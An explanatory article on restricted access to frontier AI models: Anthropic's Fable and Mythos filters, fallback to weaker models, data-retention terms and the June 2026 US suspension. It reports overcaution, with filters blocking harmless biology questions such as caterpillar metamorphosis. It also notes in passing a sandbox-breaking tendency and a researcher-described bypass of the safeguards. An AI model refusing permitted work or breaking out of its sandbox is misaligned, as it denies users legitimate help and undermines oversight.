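# Restricted access to frontier AI models compared with no access

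## What restricted access means

Restricted access to a frontier model means using one of the most capable general AI systems of its time under limits. The limits may cover who can use the model, for which topics, how deep their access goes, how long it lasts, or what the contract allows. Developers impose them because the newest models can help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology as well as ordinary research.

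A biologist in November 2026 may have only restricted access to Claude Fable 5.2, which the US company Anthropic sells to the general public. She can use it to write software and work through long technical problems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), however, automatic filters block most biology research tasks, and an older, less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a version with fewer filters, which the company offers only to organisations it has vetted. If her organisation does not qualify, she can use the public version for the work its filters allow, or go without it.

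### Five questions about access, and a sixth

"Restricted" covers several quite different arrangements. Five questions tell them apart.

| Question | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model? | The public, paying customers, vetted organisations | Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations |
| For which tasks? | Topics and types of request | Claude Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points) |
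| How deeply? | Queries, fine-tuning, internals, weights | OpenAI let customers query and fine-tune GPT-4 but kept the weights |
| When and for how long? | Launch dates, trial periods, suspensions | US authorities blocked Mythos 5 in June 2026, then allowed limited access |
| On what terms? | Price, data retention, permitted uses | Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default |

Who has access can change from month to month. In late November 2026, for instance, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2 for verified public-sector security teams through a part of Amazon's cloud for US government work.

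Access to a model can vary in depth. With query access, a user sends a request and reads the answer. Fine-tuning access lets her train the model further on her own examples. Access to internals lets her inspect the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. With a copy of the weights, which are the model's parameters, she can run and alter the model on her own machines. A provider may offer some of these levels without the others. For example, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) listed GPT-4 as a model that customers could fine-tune but not host themselves.

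A researcher can also lose access. When a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos in June 2026, the security companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to an earlier preview version, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The government's concern was national security, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Access can also be time-limited for reasons unrelated to danger. Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscription plans for two weeks and planned to charge for it separately after that until it had enough computing capacity, according to its launch post.

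Contract terms can prevent a customer from using a model just as a filter can. A hospital laboratory that has promised patients never to let an outside company store their data may have to turn down a model whose provider keeps data for 30 days. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic is testing an alternative with a few customers, in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and answers that stay in the customer's own systems.

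The sixth question, which applies to every row of the table, is whether the user knows when a limit is in force. Opacity means that she cannot tell whether, when or why a restriction applies. A hidden restriction goes further by weakening an answer without her knowledge, and Fable 5 launched with one alongside its visible limits. Before Fable, Solaiman and colleagues warned that a chat interface can conceal content filters applied on top of a model, so that users misjudge how well the model itself performs. Providers can also change the underlying model without notice.

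### How a classifier and a fallback handle a request

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers under the Project Glasswing scheme. Both had the same price, but they differed in their safeguards and in who could buy them.

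One model is sold in two forms because much advanced biology and security work is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. In an example Anthropic gives, gene therapists use certain simple viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. Without specific training for the task, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic argues that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A filter that checks only the text of a question cannot easily distinguish that person from a gene therapist.

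With Fable 5, a request passes through these steps:

1. The researcher sends her request to Fable 5.
2. Safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check it for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (the use of one model's answers to train another).
3. If no classifier flags the request, Fable 5 answers it.
4. If a classifier does flag it, Fable 5 stops. In Anthropic's own apps the request goes automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This is the fallback.
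5. Software that connects through the API, the channel by which other programs use the model, receives a refusal unless its programmer has turned the fallback on. The refusal usually carries a category label such as "cyber" or "bio".
6. If every fallback model declines as well, the researcher receives the last refusal.

*Refusals and fallback*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that each response identifies the model that produced it and that a marker shows where one model took over from another. A classifier can trigger the fallback partway through an answer. If the text is arriving piece by piece, the fallback model continues from what the first model had written; otherwise it starts afresh. Only a classifier's decision triggers the fallback, while a server fault or an exhausted usage limit produces an error.

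The design depends on the weaker model being too weak to do harm with the questions passed to it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. For a researcher with a harmless question, this is better than a refusal because she gets an answer. But the answer comes from the weaker model, and the question may have been the hardest part of her project.

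After a fallback in the API, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, if the fallback is still switched on. One biology question can therefore send her later, unrelated questions to the weaker model too. The answers to those questions carry no handover marker, because no model declined the questions, but each response still names the model that wrote it. A refusal may also come without a category, so she has to guess the reason.

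According to the earlier edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, near launch Anthropic did not charge for refusals that came before any output. It later began charging for them in some categories, including biology and AI development, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As a result, a biologist whose legitimate request triggers the filter now pays for the refusal.

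What a vetted user gets depends on her field, so it would be too simple to call Fable the restricted model and Mythos the unrestricted one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Mythos 5 lacks the classifiers, but the launch post is more precise. Glasswing partners received a version without the cyber safeguards. For selected biologists, Anthropic planned a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still in place.

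The limits have changed with each release. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card that Fable 5.1 allowed some searching for software vulnerabilities, but that its safeguards still covered the same risky dual-use exchanges as before. Anthropic again released one model in two forms with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Help Net Security, blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

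Version 5.2 also added a restriction that was built in during training and doesn't use a classifier. Anthropic held back the model's progress in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. Since Fable and Mythos share the underlying model, the limit should apply to both, and vetting a user would not lift it.

### From structured access to degrees of access

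The idea behind these arrangements is called structured access, a term that predates them. Shevlane (2022) used it in *Structured Access* to mean a controlled, arm's-length interaction between an AI system and its user. The controls are meant to limit harmful use and to stop the user from escaping those limits by modifying the system or building a copy.

At the time, AI researchers were debating "publication norms", meaning which code and models to share and which to withhold. Shevlane thought this question was too narrow. A trained model is information, a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool that people can use without seeing the file. He compared this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

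His case against relying on selective disclosure used the chatbot DialoGPT. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could either get no text or find replacement code online and get everything, with no option in between. A developer can't recall a file once others have copied it, but a developer who keeps the model on its own servers can set rules for each query, watch for misuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe.

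One of his early examples was OpenAI's GPT-3, which was available to approved users through a web interface and an API. He also distinguished controls built into the software from controls on the procedure for gaining access. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses. Anthropic's restraint on AI-research skills in version 5.2 is a software control, and its verification programmes are procedural controls.

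Shevlane argued that structured access need not mean secrecy about the technology, since outside academics could test a private model at arm's length. Shevlane also argued that companies need not make all the decisions, since governments could regulate them or other bodies could take over the role. The June 2026 suspension supports the second point, though in a way researchers may not welcome, because whoever can withdraw a tool can also withdraw it from people who were using it well.

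For several years afterwards, much of the debate still placed models on a line from "open" to "closed", with downloadable weights at one end. Solaiman and colleagues objected that release determines only whether a component is available. Whether people can do anything with it also depends on resources such as hardware and money, on technical usability, and on utility, which includes the languages a model handles. Their main example was Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Running it locally took at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in total, not counting the servers. GPT-4 was closed, but anyone with an account could use it for a few dollars, so a small university group might well have had more practical access to GPT-4 than to Llama.

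Openness still has practical benefits. Other companies can host an open-weight model and sell access to it cheaply, as they did with Llama. A laboratory that runs its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it likes, which matters for repeating experiments. The 2025 work shifted the question from whether a model is open to what a particular person can do with it.

### Using a model, studying it and auditing its developer

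What a person needs from a model depends on their purpose. The biologist wants a tool, so she needs good answers to her questions at a price she can afford. She has no use for the weights.

Scientists who study the model itself need a different kind of access. Drawing on a review of earlier research and interviews with AI researchers, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* found that lack of access often limits their work and that the access they need varies greatly by research area. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, often requires the weights. Other work requires less, and the paper recommends a dedicated "research API" that would give outsiders enough access for their studies without handing over the model.

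Fallback helps the biologist, who would rather have Opus 4.8's answer than none, but it can spoil a measurement. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes this happening in tests of Fable 5 run through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code recorded each switch of model in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had done. Those who did not would have published a score for a mixture of two models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes fallback an optional setting in its evaluation software.

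Auditing a developer means examining the company's conduct and whether its claims are true, and some of this requires no access to a model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compares that card with earlier cards from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its stated aim was to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, without testing the models. That kind of audit can show that a claim lacks support, but to find out whether the claim is true, an auditor may need access to internal records, staff and unreleased systems, which even unlimited queries to Mythos would not provide.

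### What remains without access

The no-access baseline usually includes other AI models. A researcher without the frontier model can still use an older commercial model, a competitor's product, or an open-weight model that she can run without the developer's permission. When Fable 5 appeared, Opus 4.8 stayed on sale under the same conditions as before, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* notes that nobody had to use Fable.

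How much a restriction matters depends on what restricted access is compared with. Anthropic reports that on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2, with its safeguards on, scored 74.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. On this test, the safeguards lowered the score by less than one percentage point, while switching from Fable to GPT-6 Astra, the next-best model in the comparison, would lower it by more than six. These are the developer's own figures, and the small gap between Fable and Mythos suggests that few of the tasks involved a blocked topic.

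For a biologist, the benefit depends on how many of her questions are blocked. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scores much like Opus 4.8 where its classifiers trigger, because she is in effect using Opus 4.8. If nearly all her questions are blocked, Fable 5 gives her roughly the baseline she already had, with a 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced for Mythos-class models. If only a small share are blocked, she has a much stronger model for the rest.

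## The case that restricted access is better than none

The simplest case for restricted access is that a researcher can always turn it down. When Fable 5 went on sale, the biologist kept every tool she already had and gained one more. If Fable helps with a task, she uses it, and otherwise she works as she did before.

Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it is at least as good in every situation and better in some. On this argument, having the offer dominates not having it, because she can still do anything she would have done without it, and adding an option to a list can't make the best option on it worse.

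The argument that restricted access is better than none holds only if a user's old tools stay available on the old terms, as Opus 4.8 did in June 2026, and she can tell when the new tool is better. If she can't tell, the extra option can leave her worse off, for example when she gives Fable a task that her own software would have done more accurately.

### Good's theorem on free information

A 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good deals with this problem of judgement, at least where the model supplies information. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts. One person betting on a horse knows only that the champion jockey will ride it, while another knows that and much more about the race. Each can work out a correct probability from what they know, and Ayer asked why anyone would still rather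 bet using the second person's probability.

Good's answer compares acting now with making a free observation first. Suppose an agent must pick one of several acts Aⱼ without knowing which of several hypotheses Hᵢ is true. Let uᵢⱼ be the value of Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true, and let Eₖ be the possible results of the observation.

1. If she acts now, she picks the act with the highest expected value, which is maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.
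2. If she looks first, she picks the best act for whichever result she sees. Averaged over the results, this is worth Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.
3. The probabilities of the results add up to one, so the value of acting now can also be written as maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.
4. The two expressions now differ only in the order of "max" and "sum over results". In one she chooses a single act to cover every result, and in the other she chooses afresh for each result. Choosing afresh can't do worse, since she could pick the same act every time.

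Looking before acting is strictly better unless the same act is best whatever the result. Others saw this before Good. Torsell lists an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a closely related argument that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931, and a 1954 proof by L. J. Savage.

Example:

The biologist is deciding whether to run an experiment on a drug candidate that has a 40% chance of working. She gains 10 if the candidate works and loses 10 if it doesn't. On her own information, the experiment's expected result is 4 − 6 = −2, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. Suppose she can first ask a model that gives the right yes-or-no answer 80% of the time. There is a 32% chance that the model answers yes and the candidate works, and a 12% chance that the model answers yes and the candidate fails. If she runs the experiment only after a yes, her expected result is 3.2 − 1.2 = 2, compared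 with 0 without the model.

She will still lose money in some cases because the model is sometimes wrong. The theorem is about expected value, so it doesn't guarantee that any single decision will turn out well. It also holds only under certain conditions, each of which matters for access to AI models.

Good required that the cost of the information be negligible. In the example, the biologist should not ask when asking costs her more than 2.

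She also has to know how reliable the information is. Suppose the model is right only half the time on this topic, but she still believes it is right 80% of the time. Running the experiment after a yes then gives 2 − 3 = −1, so she would have done better not to ask. She can allow for this with an open fallback, because she knows that a weaker model wrote the answer, but not with a hidden restriction.

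The biologist can know how reliable the model is without being certain of what she has learned from it. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the same result for an agent who learns something only with some probability and updates by a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. But that probability must be definite. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not extend to agents whose beliefs are imprecise. The biologist's beliefs would be imprecise if she could say only that the model is right somewhere between 50% and 80% of the time. Following its yes would then be worth anything from −1 to 2, with the break-even point at 60%, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that asking is worthwhile. Such imprecision is probably normal for a model that is a few days old.

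Finally, making the observation must not change the facts her decision depends on, including what other people do. If a funder cuts her budget on hearing that she has Fable, the proof doesn't apply. For the same reason, it doesn't cover the effects of access on bargaining and dependence. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" when it is stated without the conditions the proof needs.

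Researchers also use models to write code and check derivations. The ideal agent in Good's proof would not need this help, because she never makes a mistake in logic or arithmetic. The theorem therefore offers little support for restricted access for this kind of work, and the case for it depends instead on researchers being free to decline it.

### A worked example with 100 tasks

Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks. Each is worth 1 if she does it with her baseline tools and 2 if she does it with the frontier model. The frontier model's filters openly block 30 of the tasks and pass them to a fallback that is as good as her baseline tools.

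| Access | Calculation | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Restricted | 70 × 2 + 30 × 1 | 170 |
| Full | 100 × 2 | 200 |

Restricted access is better than no access unless the fixed burden of using the model outweighs the value of 70 baseline tasks. This burden is the same however much a person uses the model. It could be a subscription, the time spent learning the model, or the months a hospital laboratory might spend getting approval for the 30-day data retention rule. People who disagree about restrictions may accept all of these figures but be making different comparisons, since restricted access is worth 30 baseline tasks less than full access and 70 more than none.

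The gain from restricted access depends on how many tasks the restrictions allow and how much better the frontier model is at them. The next table shows the largest fixed cost at which restricted access is still better than no access.

| Tasks blocked out of 100 | If an unblocked task is worth 2 | If it is worth 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 19 |
| 30 | 70 | 14 |
| 95 | 5 | 1 |

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, which would put the average user near the top row. That figure is self-reported, is based on sessions that can each contain many tasks, and averages over all users, from novelists to virologists. A biologist whose questions mostly trigger the filter belongs in the bottom row, where a modest subscription or a week of paperwork could cancel the whole gain.

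The right-hand column reflects doubt about how much better the newest model is than others. The security writer Bruce Schneier called Fable an incremental improvement and argued that we should assume other frontier models are only a few months behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026). If he is right, a researcher without access to Fable loses less than the launch figures suggest, and for a shorter time.

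Real tasks also depend on each other. Suppose the 100 tasks make up ten projects of ten tasks each, and every task in a project is worth only as much as the weakest one. If the filters block three tasks in every project, all ten projects stay at the baseline level and restricted access yields 100, the same as no access. If the 30 blocked tasks make up three whole projects, the other seven gain in full and the total is 170 again. A researcher who knows which tasks are blocked can plan around them, for instance by using the frontier model on projects that don't include them.

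### The developers' argument for releasing early

Developers make a similar calculation across all their users. At launch, Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that the company launched with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use the model at once. Waiting for much better filters would have delayed general access "by weeks or months".

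Anthropic sorts requests as clearly harmful, dual-use, very probably harmless, or clearly harmless. A perfect classifier would block the first two groups and allow the rest. Since no classifier is perfect, the company also blocks some of the "very probably harmless" requests and calls this a safety margin. A wider margin catches more disguised harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch.

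Widening a margin is quick, but narrowing one safely takes several stages of work. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which biology content the classifier should block, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still blocked harmful and dual-use requests.

Just over eight weeks passed between the launch and this update, although the government suspension took up part of that time. The update mostly helped clinicians and people with everyday health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic accepted that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. Even Fable 5.2, in November, lacked filters precise enough for professional biologists. If Anthropic had delayed the launch until it had such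 filters, programmers and mathematicians would have waited at least five months for a model that was safe enough for their work on day one. The record therefore supports the company's argument about timing, at least for users outside biology.

Early release may also speed up the narrowing. Anthropic said that the traffic it retains for 30 days would help it identify false positives, and it can't collect that traffic from a model nobody is using. It's unclear how much this traffic contributed, since the August post credits the rewritten rules and the experts and gives no figure for live use.

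### The objection that the alternative was a later and better release

These arguments all compare early restricted access with a period of no access. Critics reply that nobody proposed withholding Fable 5 from the public forever, and that the realistic alternatives were a release some weeks later with better filters or a better-designed release on the same day.

To test the first alternative, suppose the researcher in the earlier example does 100 tasks a month. The filters block 30 of them with an early release, but only 5 with a release two months later. With the later release, she completes 100 tasks a month while she waits and 195 a month afterwards.

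If the early version also improves to 5 blocked tasks after two months, she gets 170 in each of those months instead of 100, and stays 140 ahead. If the early version never improves, she stays at 170 a month, and the later release overtakes it during the eighth month. So for an ordinary user, the disagreement is about whether releasing early makes a developer slower to fix the filters. A company already selling a model may feel less pressure to fix them, or more because of the complaints.

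Early access helps the biologist less. Suppose the early version blocks 95 of her 100 monthly tasks and the later one would block 30. Early access then lets her do only 5 extra tasks a month. If the early version never improves, the later one overtakes it in total tasks completed within about five days of going on sale.

In 2026 Anthropic improved the filters for the general public, and in its own tests the August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. But the public version stayed close to the "never improves" case for professional biologists, and the company offered them a separate scheme for vetted users instead.

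In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argued that Anthropic should have set up such a scheme from the start, giving academics and non-profit AI researchers like himself access without the safeguards. This would delay no one. The public would get the filtered version on 9 June and vetted researchers would get the unfiltered one, which in the example is worth 200 a month to them instead of 170. If Anthropic could have done this, its choice between "broad blocks now" and "precise blocks later" left out the best option.

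It is harder to say whether it could have done so. At launch the company planned to admit a small number of biologists within weeks and expand from there, which suggests it lacked either the staff or the confidence to vet people in large numbers. Outsiders also can't check the estimate of "weeks or months". It comes from a company that earns money from an early launch and was considering a stock market listing at the time, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

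On 26 June OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by user. It limited access to about 20 customers whom the US administration had approved, and described this as a temporary step before wider release in the following weeks. This kind of restriction gives a few organisations nearly all of a model's capabilities but leaves everyone else, such as a university biologist outside the group, with no access to it.

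### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, its users found out what no access was like.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | On general sale | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposed export controls | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approved a partial return | Still offline | Open to selected US organisations |
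| 30 June | The government lifted the controls | Return announced | Talks on further partners continued |
| 1 July | Fable 5 came back | On sale worldwide | Restored to selected US organisations |

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026) had set a program to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it logged the first failure at 9:59 pm Eastern time. The error message included an instruction to use Opus 4.8.

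Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The order restricted access by user, but it became a complete denial because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart. Fine-grained restrictions need working checks on who is asking and what for. Without them, a government that wants to keep a model from some people may end up keeping it from everyone.

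According to Fortune (2026), the government's reason was that hostile actors might get around the safeguards. Amazon researchers had described a way to do this for some requests. The dominance argument doesn't cover this concern, because it counts only the gains and losses of the researcher who is offered restricted access. A government also has to weigh the losses of people who received no such offer, such as those whose hospital or power company suffers a cyberattack. If the expected harm is large enough, a government can reasonably prefer no access even though every researcher would prefer restricted access.

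Anthropic disputed the size of the harm. It tested less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found they could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters he saw no risk that other public models didn't also pose. Neither he nor Anthropic was neutral, but Anthropic named the models it tested, so others could repeat the comparison.

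The partial return of 26 June restored the less filtered Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, while Fable 5 stayed offline. This makes sense only if the government trusted the limit on who could use Mythos more than the filters on what Fable would answer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) confirmed the end of the controls four days later.

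### What researchers lost during the suspension

Anthropic's other models kept running throughout, so users returned to their baseline. In the 100-task example, the researcher with 30 blocked tasks would drop from 170 to 100, and the biologist with 95 blocked tasks from 105 to 100. The reports from those weeks fit this pattern, but they are personal accounts and opinions, and none measures research output before and after.

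*A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research*, an academic account, gives one example of what a user outside the blocked fields could do. The writer asked Fable for a paper on how Mythos-class models might affect higher education. The first draft, produced from a single prompt, was coherent and cited real references, but it relied too heavily on secondary sources. He then gave Fable the draft with some critical reviews and let it work alone. By the model's count, it ran for nearly 15 hours, used over 80 sub-agents (copies of itself working on parts of the job) and checked more than 120 primary sources. Almost half of its computation went on verification. The government order came soon afterwards, and he added a note at the top of his post saying that access had ended.

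He could no longer repeat or extend that work on the same model. It is less certain how much he lost compared with Opus 4.8, since he could still try that older model. He had also used up the allowance on a $200-a-month plan and bought extra credits to finish, so the cost would have mattered too for a researcher on a small budget.

Security researchers protested the loudest. About 100 security leaders called on the government to reverse the ban, saying it disarmed defenders, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). Stan also reported that the Chinese company Zhipu AI was filling the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. Stamos said the order had set a precedent against defensive security research on American models (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

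The critics' complaint that the ban hurt defenders is stronger for Mythos than for Fable. Fable's filters already sent most security work to Opus 4.8, so a defender who had only Fable lost help with general programming but little help with finding vulnerabilities. Organisations with Mythos 5 lost much more, although some of them kept the earlier preview version. The critics also argued that other public models could do what the Amazon report described. If that were true of defensive work in general, the ban would have done defenders little harm. The two arguments are consistent only if Fable and Mythos were ordinary at the simple tasks in the report and unusually good at harder ones, which is roughly what Anthropic claims.

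Fable 5 came back with tighter limits. Anthropic had added a new cybersecurity classifier to satisfy the government, and it admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In the example, an increase from 30 to 40 blocked tasks lowers the value of restricted access from 170 to 160. A programmer would be right to find this annoying but still prefer it to the 100 she had in the last two weeks of June.

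Some biologists found Fable 5 no more useful after its return. On 1 July the immunologist Derya Unutmaz posted that it was back and "as useless as before", with a screenshot in which it declined to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Other users reported blocks on questions about mitochondria and about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). Users who were blocked saw a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now". Unutmaz wrote that he would not waste any more time on the model. He was free to ignore it, as the dominance argument requires, but he had already spent time finding out that it was no use to him.

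## The case that restricted access can be worse than none

The dominance argument assumes that a researcher gives up nothing by accepting restricted access. In practice she may give up some privacy, stop maintaining her older methods, or weaken her position when she next asks the developer for better access. Any of these could leave her worse off than if the developer had offered her nothing.

### The price in data and contract terms

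The 30-day retention rule that came with Fable 5 affected organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and answers after processing them. Hospitals, banks and law firms often need such agreements. People on consumer plans saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

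Anthropic defends the rule by arguing that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange separately and then discards it would miss the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some attackers have used credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. On this view, monitoring also protects laboratories whose credentials might be stolen.

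These reasons don't help a hospital laboratory whose promise to its patients rules out any outside storage. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that financial, healthcare and legal organisations had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them.

A drawback to access doesn't defeat the dominance argument if the researcher knows about it and can decline access to avoid it. The argument fails when the drawback falls on someone other than the person who accepts access. For example, a laboratory director who sends patient records to a model gets a faster analysis, but the patients bear much of the risk of a leak.

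It can also fail when she can't estimate the expected loss from a leak. In the 100-task example, restricted access was worth 70 extra tasks. Suppose she gains that many every month, and a leak would lose her laboratory the equivalent of 10,000 tasks. If the chance of a leak is 0.5% a month, the expected loss is 50 tasks and she is better off with access. If it is 1%, the expected loss is 100 tasks and she is better off without it. Few laboratories could estimate the risk precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

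An organisation that uses Anthropic's own platform can limit the exposure by turning retention on for one workspace and keeping zero retention in the others. The laboratory could then use Fable only for code and published data, provided its staff are careful about which workspace they use.

The terms have also changed since June.

| Date in 2026 | Default rule | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic or the cloud provider keeps data for 30 days | Older models with zero retention |
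| 1 September | Same | Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention |
| 23 November | Same | Business customers can start keeping the 30-day record in their own cloud accounts |

The September change came with the launch of Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The temporary arrangement covers only a customer's internal business uses. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the November system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is in public beta.

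Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that under the November system, customers must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but can store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, periodically scans the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer receives an alert with details and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot see the data. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage.

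Temporary zero retention removes most of the original objection for a hospital laboratory that qualifies, but other terms remain. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the usage policy and the real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, and that the company may change or withdraw the arrangement.

### Building on a tool that someone else can withdraw

The dominance argument also holds only if the researcher can go back to her old tools. But a laboratory that adopts a much better tool may stop maintaining its old software and may not replace the technician who knew how to run it.

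Suppose a laboratory completes 100 tasks a month with its old methods and 170 with Fable. If it loses Fable after letting the old methods lapse, it completes only 60 a month for the six months it needs to rebuild them. It gained 70 tasks a month while it had the model, and it loses 40 a month while rebuilding, or 240 in total.

| Months with Fable | Gain while it lasted | Cost of rebuilding | Net result |
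|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 240 | −170 |
| 3 | 210 | 240 | −30 |
| 4 | 280 | 240 | +40 |
| 12 | 840 | 240 | +600 |

In this example, a laboratory that loses the model within three months would have been better off never adopting it. We can learn little about this danger from the June 2026 suspension, because it began three days after launch, before anyone had time to let old methods lapse.

Later withdrawals affected people who had relied on Claude for longer. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic began closing the accounts of many users in Russia on 1 October 2026. Some paid $200 a month and had connected through the same foreign internet address for over a year. The notices cited suspicious signals, and users could appeal, or export their conversations and delete the account. Users in Hong Kong reported similar closures.

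Anthropic does not offer Claude in either place, and its rules permit use only from supported countries. So these users were taking a risk that a researcher in Oslo or Boston does not. Their experience shows how abruptly access can end, but not how often it ends for people who follow the rules.

The effect of a restriction also depends on the tool's role in a laboratory's work. The Russian-language article *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026) reports a complaint by a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. An open-weight model produced his training examples, while Claude submitted the jobs and analysed the results. He says Anthropic's systems moved him from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5 and ended his sessions when he tried to run fine-tuning work. If so, losing Claude interrupted the whole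 process, including the parts that ran on other software. This is his account alone, and Anthropic had not commented.

Providers can also withdraw a single feature. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from making certain edits to earlier parts of a conversation, to make distillation harder. Existing accounts will face the same limit with future models, and the company expects it to affect a few customers' custom software. AWS offers the temporary zero-retention arrangement only until 31 December 2026. A hospital laboratory that moved its analysis to Fable 5.1 in September under that arrangement has four months to switch to the new safeguards or stop using the model.

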